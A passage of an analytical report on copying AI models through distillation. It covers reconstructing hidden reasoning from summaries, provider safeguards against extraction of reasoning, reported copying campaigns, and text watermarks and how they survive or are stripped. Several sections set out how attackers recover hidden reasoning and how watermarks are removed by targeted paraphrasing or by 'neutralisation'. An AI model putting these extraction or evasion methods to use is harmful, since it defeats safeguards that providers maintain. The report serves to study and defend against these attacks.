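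For both Claude and GPT-5 mini, the student trained on reconstructed working performed about as well after RL as one trained on full traces, except again on GSM8K, where reconstructed working did somewhat worse for GPT-5 mini. For Claude it did better than the full traces, even though Claude's summaries are the shortest of the three. The group reasonably infers from these results, but does not show, that the method would also work against Gemini.

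The scores from full traces also show how much there was to protect. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B after RL.

| Teacher | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-RL | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 18.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.2 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 28.8 |

The free 14-billion-parameter model taught this student at least as well as the two commercial ones. A stronger teacher may have little to add when the student is small and the questions are fairly easy. The experiment therefore shows that summaries can replace full traces in this setting, but not whether they pass on the abilities that make a leading model worth copying.

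Claude's summaries also had little to hide on some of these questions. One asks in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas, one piece a day. Claude's summary contains the formula and the whole calculation:

$$\frac{7!}{3!\,2!\,2!}=\frac{5040}{24}=210.$$

A model that reconstructs the full reasoning from a summary has almost nothing to restore here. When a problem takes thousands of words of reasoning, the summary has to leave out much more.

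The group checked that its set-up left room for improvement. When Claude reasoned at maximum effort, its full traces produced a slightly better student, at about 2.6 times the cost.

A formatting choice had a larger effect. The figures above come from students whose prompts ended with a marker that opens the reasoning. Without the marker, the averages after RL were 2 to 3 points lower, at 26.3% for Claude and 26.8% for GPT-5 mini. Before RL, the marker changed the GSM8K scores by 17 to 19 points. The group used the better version in its comparison, so the full traces were represented by their higher scores. But the large change before RL is another reason to distrust a gap measured straight after distillation, because some of that gap may reflect format rather than mathematical ability.

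### Only one student gave a clear answer

The group also tried other student models, without success. The Qwen2.5 students all performed about equally after RL. Gemma 2B and Falcon3-3B performed so poorly before RL that the group thinks they fall below the minimum ability the method needs. The result therefore comes only from Llama-3.2-3B.

It also covers only mathematics and no student above 3 billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a summary leaks information regardless of model size, though they accept that what leaks may differ for larger models. They expect, but did not test, similar results for agents that write software, because such agents produce many intermediate outputs as well as a final answer.

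### Longer reasoning and larger students

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used larger students and much longer reasoning, but ran no RL. Their students were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the hidden traces averaged about 6,100 tokens when DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher. They used traces from an open reasoning model to train a model to reconstruct hidden reasoning, then applied it to the outputs of stronger teachers. One of their tests was JEEBench, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

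The figures below come from the more realistic case, in which the reconstructing model had learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model much weaker than R1.

| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Reconstructed from answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
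| Reconstructed from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| Full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Before RL, even the full traces added only a point to Qwen's MATH500 scores, so that column is little help in judging summaries. In two of the other three columns, reasoning reconstructed from summaries gave about half the benefit of the full traces, so showing only summaries protected about half of what the teacher could offer. In the remaining column, the reconstructed reasoning gave the full benefit, and the summaries protected nothing.

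Without the summaries, training helped the copier very little. This partly answers the question left open by Javaheri and colleagues' controls, because it shows that the summaries contributed something the answers didn't, at least before RL. A provider who stopped showing summaries would have denied this copier most of the gain.

Reconstructing R1's traces from answers alone worked much better when the reconstructing model had learned from R1's own traces. This raised Qwen's JEEBench score to 33.2%, but a copier who already has R1's traces doesn't need to reconstruct them.

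The group also tested a commercial teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, whose summaries were about a quarter as long as its hidden reasoning. Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any of this training, 16.4% after training on summaries and answers, and 52.4% after training on reconstructed working. The copier therefore gained about 10 points over the original Llama. The gap between the two trained versions was 36 points because training on summaries had made Llama much worse.

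In that test, the reconstructing model had learned from R1, which is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. Llama scored 59.6% when trained directly on R1's traces, so the copier would have done better without the commercial model. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any reasoning model the copier already has. With the weaker model's help, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 28.3% before training and 19.7% after training on the weaker model's own traces.

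Qwen's score on MATH500 depended heavily on the number of requests. With 5,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 67.0%, below its starting point. It scored 77.6% with 10,000 answers and 80.8% with 15,000. The 10,000 answers cost about 173 dollars, so price is no obstacle, but a provider that stopped the copier at 5,000 would have prevented any gain on this test.

How RL would change these results is unknown. OpenAI has compared exact traces with summaries in its own experiments. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after further training, exact traces were better only at the largest computing budget tested.

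### How far reconstruction can go

Javaheri and colleagues argue that if an output keeps the meaning of the full working, a copier can rebuild something close enough to train on. The rebuilt text only has to help the student solve harder problems occasionally, because RL can then train the student to solve them reliably. A provider could prevent this by removing meaning from its outputs, but that would also harm honest customers. A researcher and a copier may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would obstruct both equally. Javaheri and colleagues expect customers to move to a competitor if this happened, and conclude that defences acting on one answer at a time probably can't prevent copying.

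The first half of this argument has a limit. Let $Q$ be the question, $T$ the teacher's hidden working, $S$ what the provider shows and $R$ the reconstructed working. The reconstructing model sees only $Q$ and $S$, and processing them cannot add information about $T$, so

$$I(T;R\mid Q)\le I(T;S\mid Q).$$

The reconstruction can't contain more information about the teacher's working than the summary did. Everything else in it must come from the reconstructing model. The method therefore works when the provider has removed steps that the copier's own models can supply, such as the algebra in the remainder problem. If the provider removes an idea that those models would never find, the copier gets a solution with a missing step or a plausible error.

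The reconstruction doesn't have to match the original, because a copier can use any valid solution. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a method for rebuilding a teacher's reasoning from visible answers alone, and warns that a more accurate student does not prove the method has recovered the teacher's actual reasoning. An improved student is also weak evidence of how much the teacher's output leaked, because some of the improvement may come from the reconstructing model.

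A copier with a stronger reconstructing model can fill larger gaps in the summarised reasoning. That copier also needs the teacher less, as the comparison between R1 and GPT-5.4 mini showed. Reconstruction should be most valuable to copiers between the weakest and the strongest, whose models can follow an argument given its outline but couldn't find the outline themselves. The experiments with Llama-3.2-3B seem to fall in that range. Nobody has shown that the same holds for research problems, where a single missing step may be the whole difficulty.

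Zhang and colleagues also argue that a copier can get around defences that make the visible reasoning hard to imitate, by ignoring it and reconstructing the steps from the answers alone. This would apply to the rewriting methods in the previous section, which leave the final answer intact. Zhang and colleagues' results give the argument limited support, because reconstruction from answers barely helped when the copier had only a weak reasoning model.

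### What honest customers would lose

The second half of the argument is about what customers lose. *DistillGuard* claims that any output useful to legitimate users is also useful for distillation. *The Distillation Game* claims more cautiously that outputs which make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate, and treats the provider's problem as a trade-off between usefulness and resistance to imitation.

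*DistillGuard* gives weak evidence that hiding the reasoning seriously harms customers, because the step that deleted the reasoning probably damaged many of the teacher's answers too.

The proof example is more convincing, but it concerns the answer that a customer asked for. Hidden reasoning, by contrast, includes false starts, checks and choices between methods, which a customer can often do without. All three leading providers already withhold it, and customers have not forced them to reveal it. People who want to check how a model reached its conclusion still lose something. But a provider can evidently remove a good deal and still sell the product, so the claim that competition rules out removing content is too strong.

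Computer code fits the argument better. Removing the reasoning in *DistillGuard* did not lower the student's programming score, and the paper suggests this is because the code itself contains the logic of the solution. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on bare answers to programming questions instead of adding reconstructed working, its HumanEval+ score rose from 20.7% to 51.2%. The provider can't withhold the code because it is what the customer is paying for.

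Even for code, this depends on the task. The same change lowered Llama's score from 10.0% to 5.3% on LiveCodeBench, which has longer and harder programming problems. Training on either reconstructed working or R1's full traces had also left Llama below its untrained score of 13.1% on that benchmark.

Javaheri and colleagues allow one exception to their conclusion, which is that a provider can refuse requests in a whole field, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5. That reportedly stopped a rival company from using the model to improve its own cyber capabilities. Security researchers lose a useful tool, but customers in other fields are unaffected, and a refusal contains no solution for a copier to reconstruct.

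## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own defences

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an experiment on how much copiers gain from its models' hidden reasoning. The company compared student models after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI and Anthropic have also published much better-known figures on how much hidden reasoning copiers still obtain, but these don't measure the copies themselves.

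### Exact reasoning and visible outputs

OpenAI studied how cyber capabilities pass from a teacher model to a student model. It started every training run from the same pretrained model. Some students learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries, and tool interactions (the model's exchanges with other programs) that a customer normally sees. Others had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The teacher's work came from programming and defensive security tasks, according to OKDiario. Because the visible material was the baseline, the study measures what the hidden reasoning adds, not the student's total gain from the teacher.

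After supervised fine-tuning, the students with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OKDiario reports that after RL they led only at the largest amount of computation tested and fell behind at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says less precisely that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". An inference budget is the computation a model may use while answering, for example to reason longer or make more attempts. Neither account gives scores, so they don't show how large the gaps were.

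Exact traces may teach a student to reason at length. Under a tight budget, such a student could reach the limit before it answers, while one trained on summaries answers sooner. If a larger budget means more attempts, exact traces may instead have taught the student solutions that it finds only occasionally.

The budget that matters depends on what the copier wants. For a company selling a cheap model, low budgets matter most, and at those budgets hiding the reasoning gave OpenAI no protection after RL. Someone attacking an important computer system can spend heavily on one target and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI is worried about the attacker, so it can reasonably conclude that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of cyberattack capabilities. If OKDiario's version is right, though, that conclusion is based on a single budget.

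### Where this agrees with the university experiments

Javaheri and colleagues also found that RL removes much of the advantage that full reasoning has over summaries. Both studies suggest that testing straight after supervised fine-tuning overstates how well hidden reasoning is protected.

In the university experiments, the copier first had to reconstruct the reasoning, whereas OpenAI apparently trained its student models directly on the visible material. Those models may have been able to learn without reconstructed reasoning because the material included program code and tool interactions. A copier who also reconstructed the reasoning might do even better, and OpenAI's study would then overstate the protection.

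The studies' results may differ at high compute budgets. Javaheri and colleagues scored one attempt per question, so they could have missed an advantage that appears only with more computation.

Neither news account mentions an RL-only baseline for OpenAI's student models, so it is unclear how much either kind of material still helped after RL. OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its hidden reasoning as valuable, which makes its report of a partly contrary result more credible.

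### What the fall to 0.2% measures

OpenAI also tested how often automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses could recover its hidden reasoning. For reasoning from an earlier prompt, it found an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the results pool six attacker models, none of which had access to the target's internals.

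The new safeguards include training the model to refuse requests for its reasoning, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and limits on reusing reasoning elsewhere. Since the model and the safeguards changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

A low success rate still yields a lot of data if the copier tries often enough. If each attempt is an independent try at one trace, a copier who makes $N$ attempts with a success rate of $s$ can expect $Ns$ traces. The table shows how many attempts it would take to collect 8,000 traces, about the number in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments.

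| Success rate | Attempts needed for 8,000 traces |
|---|---|
| 54.0% | 14,800 |
| 22.9% | 34,900 |
| 0.9% | 889,000 |
| 0.2% | 4,000,000 |

The largest copiers could make four million attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to one company, MiniMax. But a copier who has to send 270 times as many requests is much easier to notice, so the low success rate helps most when the provider also watches for distillation campaigns.

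One attacker model could also succeed much more often than the average. If five of the six attacker models had never succeeded and the sixth had succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%, assuming equal numbers of attempts. A real copier would use the sixth model's method and need about 667,000 attempts.

### What Anthropic's 90 to 99% measures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported "early evidence" in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. The reduction is in reasoning tokens extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, screens requests with a two-stage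 classifier, and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the 90–99% figure covers only Anthropic's own platform, so it doesn't show whether copiers gave up or turned to other providers. The number of attacks counted presumably also depends on detection, so better evasion could lower it just as better protection does. The figure also leaves out final answers and code, which a copier can still collect and train on. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold against new methods.

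Anthropic puts the false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests wrongly flagged, below 0.1%. If attacks are rare, most flagged requests could still be legitimate. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are extraction attempts and that the classifier catches 99 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 legitimate requests, or 91% of everything it flags. The customers who sent them may also be charged, because since 24 September Anthropic has billed for some requests that it blocks before any answer. The company has borne costs too, and says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

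### How much data a copier would still need

To see what a tenfold cut in data would achieve, let $M$ be the number of traces a copier could collect before the new defence, $c$ the factor by which the defence reduces it, and $n$ the number the copier needs to reach a target score after RL. The defence keeps the copier from that target only if

$$\frac{M}{c}<n.$$

The companies' figures concern $c$. Whether a copy ends up weaker also depends on $n$, and RL may change $n$ a great deal.

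Suppose a copier has 100,000 traces, exactly as many as it needs to reach its target by distillation alone, and that adding RL reduces the requirement to 5,000. A defence that cuts the number of traces by 90% leaves the copier with 10,000, twice as many as it needs, while a 99% cut leaves 1,000, which is too few. These numbers are invented, but they show that the difference between a 90% and a 99% cut could determine whether a defence works or fails completely.

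Judging by some real cases, RL could substantially reduce the number of examples needed. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 examples. A hundredfold cut would leave 8,000, which is more than DeepSeek used to prepare R1 for RL and about as many as helped Javaheri and colleagues' Llama student. But that student was learning fairly easy mathematics, so harder skills might need far more examples.

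RL could also make a large collection of traces more useful, because a student trained on only a few may lack ideas that RL could otherwise reinforce. In Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's experiment, which didn't use RL, one student needed more than 5,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini before its MATH500 score improved. It is unknown whether RL would have lowered that number.

To find out, someone could train otherwise identical students on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 traces, give them all the same RL, and compare them with an RL-only model. The test should include carefully chosen traces, because a copier with a limited supply would use it on the most useful questions.

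### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges mostly involved reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

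Some of this output was useful for RL. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so Claude in effect supplied the reward. Copiers can also have a teacher write tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on. The university retests did not use the teacher during RL. A copier who keeps using it at that stage might repair a damaged student faster, and would not need any hidden reasoning.

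In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

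Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations. In talks with the US Commerce Department, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article also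 says that distillation is not illegal.

### Finding a campaign across many accounts

The exchanges Anthropic reported in February average fewer than 700 per account. For a July 2026 campaign against OpenAI, the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, or about four each. Limiting each account's usage would hardly affect such a campaign.

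Batch-level detection can still reveal requests spread across many accounts. Suppose one narrow type of request normally makes up 1 in 10,000. Among a million requests, a provider would expect about 100 of that type, with a standard deviation of about 10 if customers act independently. If 500 new accounts send four each, no single account looks unusual, but the total rises by 2,000, or 200 standard deviations. Real customers are less independent, since a popular product or a university course can also produce thousands of similar requests, so providers need other evidence before they ban anyone.

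Anthropic found shared payment methods and synchronised timing among DeepSeek's accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the US advisory, including nonstop use and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Campaigns can still be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Moonshot used several types of account, and one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed requests meant to copy the model with those of ordinary customers.

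Banning accounts prevents further collection, whatever training the copier has planned, but it can't take back the answers already collected, so speed matters. The July campaign that OpenAI reported began at a low volume on the 1st, and the company had fully disrupted it by the 28th. Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. But the copier can open new accounts and add what they collect to the earlier data. A useful measure would be the total that one copier gathers across all its accounts and providers. No single company can see that total, which is a good reason to share information, as both companies and the US agencies recommend.

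### Altered answers for suspected copiers

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected copiers, which a provider can do without banning the account. Help Net Security lists options including shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and a silent switch to a less capable model. This approach combines batch-level detection with a response-level defence.

The university research gives some reasons to doubt this defence. Ngo and Chattopadhyay showed that a copier can clean up a misleading style, and Javaheri and colleagues' smallest student model learned as much from a weaker teacher as from a stronger one. According to the US agencies, the Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures. A copier who notices the altered answers can discard them, in which case the defence only reduces the amount of training data.

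### Refusing a whole field

A student model may learn a dangerous ability from answers in related fields, even if the provider refuses every request in the dangerous field itself. OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless programming and defensive security answers may learn skills that also work for attacks. Its study trained students on such tasks and then tested their cyber capabilities. RL could strengthen skills acquired this way, but the published results don't show how much it did.

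Providers could widen the refusals to cover defensive work, but they would lose many legitimate customers. They could also screen customers more carefully. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for security research, education and startups because copiers often exploited those accounts.

The cyber abilities of recent Chinese models are weak evidence on whether refusals work. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable model with downloadable weights at the time. That assessment measured the model's abilities, so it can't show how much of them came from American models and how much from Zhipu's own training.

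## Watermarks and other marks after the copy is trained further

Watermarks make a copy recognisable without making it worse, so a mark survives further training if the owner can still detect it. Researchers have tested this for only a few kinds of mark.

### How a key marks text

The standard text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model writes each token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and without the key the split looks random. The program then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. If the green tokens together had probability $G$, they now have

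$$G'=\frac{G\,e^{\delta}}{G\,e^{\delta}+1-G}.$$

With $\delta=3$, a green probability of 0.25 becomes 0.87. But if a red token has a probability of 0.999, the green probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.02. The mark therefore appears mostly where several words are plausible, and hardly at all in the digits of a calculation.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a passage of $T$ tokens contains $N$ green ones, the test statistic is

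$$z=\frac{N-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

One marked passage in the original paper contains 28 green tokens, where unmarked text of the same length would have about 9. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, the passage is 36 tokens long, the standard deviation of the green-token count is 2.6 and $z$ is 7.3. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked passages of that length would contain so many green tokens.

Google's Gemini uses a different scheme, SynthID-Text, which also depends on a key and the preceding tokens. It draws several candidate tokens and uses the key to pick one through a knockout tournament. According to *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude's watermark is a version of the same scheme.

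### What a student inherits

A student trained on marked text learns to favour green tokens too, but only weakly. Each green list belongs to one particular prefix, so learning which tokens are green after "the" doesn't help the student predict which are green after "of". The student shows the mark only after prefixes that appeared often in its training text.

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the inherited signal weakens as the prefix gets longer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a marked teacher, then ran each test on a million tokens generated by the student. The table gives median p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no mark.

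| Preceding tokens used with the key | Green-list watermark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below $10^{-25{,}000}$ | below $10^{-4{,}000}$ |
| 1 | below $10^{-2{,}500}$ | below $10^{-800}$ |
| 2 | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Longer prefixes are more varied, so the student sees each one less often. If the versions in Gemini and Claude use two or more preceding tokens, this test would not detect the watermark in a student like Pan's, even before any further training.

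An owner can detect a weak signal more easily by choosing what to test. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a student's inheritance of a watermark can be detected reliably, and this inheritance is now usually called "radioactivity". When they had the student's weights, they fed the student marked text from the teacher and recorded which token it predicted at each point, because those prefixes were most likely to reveal the mark. They skipped any prefix that had already occurred in the passage, because the student might copy a green token it had just read. By scoring up to millions of tokens, they obtained a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when only 5% of the student's training text carried the mark.

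The evidence was much stronger when the owner knew which answers the copier had probably used. With the same 5% of marked text, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ if one in a thousand of the answers on the owner's list had gone into the training data, and below $10^{-30}$ if one in ten had. A provider that links accounts to a copier to ban them can therefore also use those accounts' records to test the copier's model later.

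### Choosing tokens that students will learn from

The ordinary watermark raises the score of every green token equally, even those that make no sense in context. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates the change on tokens from which a student should learn the mark. It adapts antidistillation sampling, which picks tokens to harm a student, so that it picks tokens to make the student more likely to produce green tokens after training.

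As before, the provider uses a stand-in student. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the stand-in gives to token $t$, and $L$ the total probability it gives to green tokens. The teacher's score for $t$ then changes by $\lambda\Delta_t$, where

$$\Delta_t=\begin{cases}q_t\,(1-L)&\text{if } t \text{ is green}\\-q_t\,L&\text{if } t \text{ is red.}\end{cases}$$

This is the rate at which $L$ rises as the stand-in's score for $t$ rises. It approximates how much a student learns from $t$, and the approximation is exact if only the stand-in's last layer can change. The probabilities below are invented, with $L=0.51$.

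| Next token | List | $q_t$ | Ordinary watermark | $\Delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | green | 0.50 | +1 | +0.245 |
| thus | red | 0.30 | 0 | −0.153 |
| hence | red | 0.19 | 0 | −0.097 |
| kiwi | green | 0.01 | +1 | +0.005 |

The ordinary watermark promotes an implausible word like "kiwi" as much as a plausible one like "so", which damages the text. The fingerprint barely promotes "kiwi" and mainly affects the choice between plausible words.

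To test a suspect, the owner gives it $n$ contexts with different endings and computes $g$, the average probability that it gives to green tokens. For a model that has never been near the key, $g$ should be close to $\gamma$, and a cautious p-value is

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.5$. Suppose a student gives green tokens 51% of the probability, one point above $\gamma$, and later training halves this excess to half a point.

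| Green probability | 10,000 contexts | 50,000 contexts | 200,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.14 | 0.00005 | $4\times10^{-18}$ |
| 50.5% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.00005 |

If the excess halves, the owner needs four times as many contexts for the same evidence. With open weights this takes little compute, because one pass over a passage gives a probability at every position. With a closed model the owner has to sample a token for each context, so a faded mark soon takes a lot of sampling to find.

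In the hardest setting, the student was closed, it differed from the stand-in, and the owner didn't know its exact training data. Xu and colleagues still detected 55% of marked students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. But marking greatly reduced the teacher's accuracy, to 67% on GSM8K problems. The same model scored about 90% undefended in the antidistillation sampling experiments, although the two papers may have measured accuracy slightly differently.

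The paper's experiments vary how the student learns from the marked text, including how many of its weights are adjusted, and how much of its training text carries the mark. They don't train the student further afterwards. The fingerprint starts out stronger than an ordinary watermark for the same loss of quality, so it can weaken more before it disappears, but how fast it fades is unknown.

### Fine-tuning on unmarked data

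Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the first warning that fine-tuning on ordinary text could remove a watermark a model had learned, before anyone had proposed these marks as a defence against modern copying campaigns. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, they wanted open models to write watermarked text by themselves, so that users couldn't simply switch the watermark off. They trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked samples, and it learned the stronger watermarks well enough that detection tests gave median p-values below 0.0001.

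Fine-tuning on ordinary text weakens the mark because that text contains green tokens only at the base rate $\gamma$. A student that gives green tokens extra probability assigns too low a probability to the new text, and minimising the fine-tuning loss corrects this. The correction acts on the prefixes that appear in the new text, so the mark may last longer in subjects that the new text doesn't cover.

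The clearest measurements of this kind of forgetting come from image generators. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained two generators on marked data so that every image they produced would contain the same hidden 64-bit message. They then fine-tuned each generator on 50 unmarked images of a single class, as a customer might do to adapt it. The table shows the fraction of bits that a detector read correctly, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper prints the later values as percentages (such as "0.82%"), but they are clearly fractions.

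| Generator | Before fine-tuning | Gentle fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.995 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Autoregressive | 0.949 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The stronger version used a learning rate ten times as high. An accuracy of 0.82 means about 52 of the 64 bits are right, which would almost never happen by chance. An accuracy of 0.65 means about 42 are right, and roughly one unmarked image in a hundred would match that many by chance. An owner could still identify the mark by combining many images if the errors differ from one image to the next, but not if fine-tuning has flipped the same bits in every image.

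Here the owner had put the mark in deliberately, with full control of the training, and 50 images were enough to damage it badly. A mark that a student picks up by accident from a teacher's text could be even easier to lose. The mark survived when the group put it in the decoder, the separate network that turns the generator's internal output into pixels, because fine-tuning the generator doesn't change the decoder. A language model has no such separate part to hold the mark, and a student trained on text doesn't copy any of the teacher's parts.

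A watermark that fine-tuning seems to have removed may still be recoverable. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) studied networks whose owners had trained them to give particular wrong answers to a secret set of inputs. Fine-tuning weakened this watermark, but retraining on the owner's original data, without the secret inputs, fully restored it in some networks. The method worked only if fine-tuning hadn't changed the weights too much, and it requires the owner to have some way to retrain the suspect model. The networks were also direct copies of the owner's model rather than distilled students, so the result is only a reason to try the method on students.

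### Removing the mark on purpose

Pan and colleagues tested three ways a copier who suspects a watermark could try to remove it. Two use a paraphrasing model to rewrite the teacher's text before training, either without targeting particular tokens or while avoiding those that seem to be green. In the third, which they call neutralisation, the copier trains on the marked text and then lowers the scores of the seemingly green tokens whenever the student generates text.

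The copier doesn't have the key, but can work out many of the green tokens by comparing the student's next-token probabilities before and after distillation. For example, the copier can average the change in these probabilities over all the training passages that end in "the". Changes that come from the subject matter differ from passage to passage and mostly cancel out. A watermark that depends only on the preceding token shifts these probabilities the same way every time, so its effect remains in the average.

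The figures below are for the green-list watermark with one preceding token. The student scored 2.64 on MT-Bench, the conversation test, before distillation.

| Treatment | p-value at 10,000 tokens | p-value at 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4\times10^{-28}$ | $8\times10^{-79}$ | 3.99 |
| Blind paraphrase | 0.002 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrase | 0.69 | 0.74 | 2.94 |
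| Neutralisation | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.02 |

Targeted paraphrasing hid the mark but lost most of what the student had gained from the teacher. Neutralisation kept the gain but seems to have left a weak mark, although Pan's group concluded that it removed the mark thoroughly. In the group's results, $z$ rises from about 1.3 at 10,000 tokens to 2.2 at 30,000, as it would if a small constant bias remained. With the same bias, it would reach about 7 at 300,000 tokens, which is overwhelming evidence of the mark. The group tested other watermarks on up to a million tokens. Neutralisation also leaves the mark in the student's weights, so it can protect a copier who runs the model as a service but not one who publishes the weights.

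Copying from several providers weakens each one's mark, even if the copier doesn't try to remove it. When half of the training text came from a teacher with a green-list watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-value for the first rose from $4\times10^{-28}$ to $6\times10^{-9}$ and for the second from $7\times10^{-11}$ to 0.003. Part of this is dilution, since each teacher supplied half as much text. The group found that with enough teachers, the marks became very hard to detect while the student performed just as well. The companies that US agencies accuse of distillation reportedly used several American models.

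None of these attacks involves training the student again after distillation. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) tests this, but on image classifiers. Its method, TwinMark, hides a 64-bit message in both the scores a classifier gives to each class and its internal description of the image (its features), because a copier may train a student to match either. A student that matched the scores inherited the mark in the scores with 11% of the bits wrong, and one that matched the features inherited the mark in the features with 3% wrong. Guessing would get 50% wrong.

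The students then went through five removal treatments, including fine-tuning every layer and pruning parts of the network before fine-tuning. Four of the five erased the mark in the scores, leaving 45 to 48% of its bits wrong. The mark in the features stayed detectable in all ten students after every treatment. This is limited evidence of durability, because none of the treatments retrained the part of the network where the owner looks for the mark. A copier can also hide the mark by rotating the features, which needs no training.

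All five treatments also lowered the students' accuracy, from 58–59% to between 40 and 47%. Unmarked students lost about as much, so the treatments themselves caused the drop, not the loss of the mark. No copier would accept such a drop, so TwinMark's results show what harsh training can erase but give little evidence of what would happen under the training a copier would do to improve a model.

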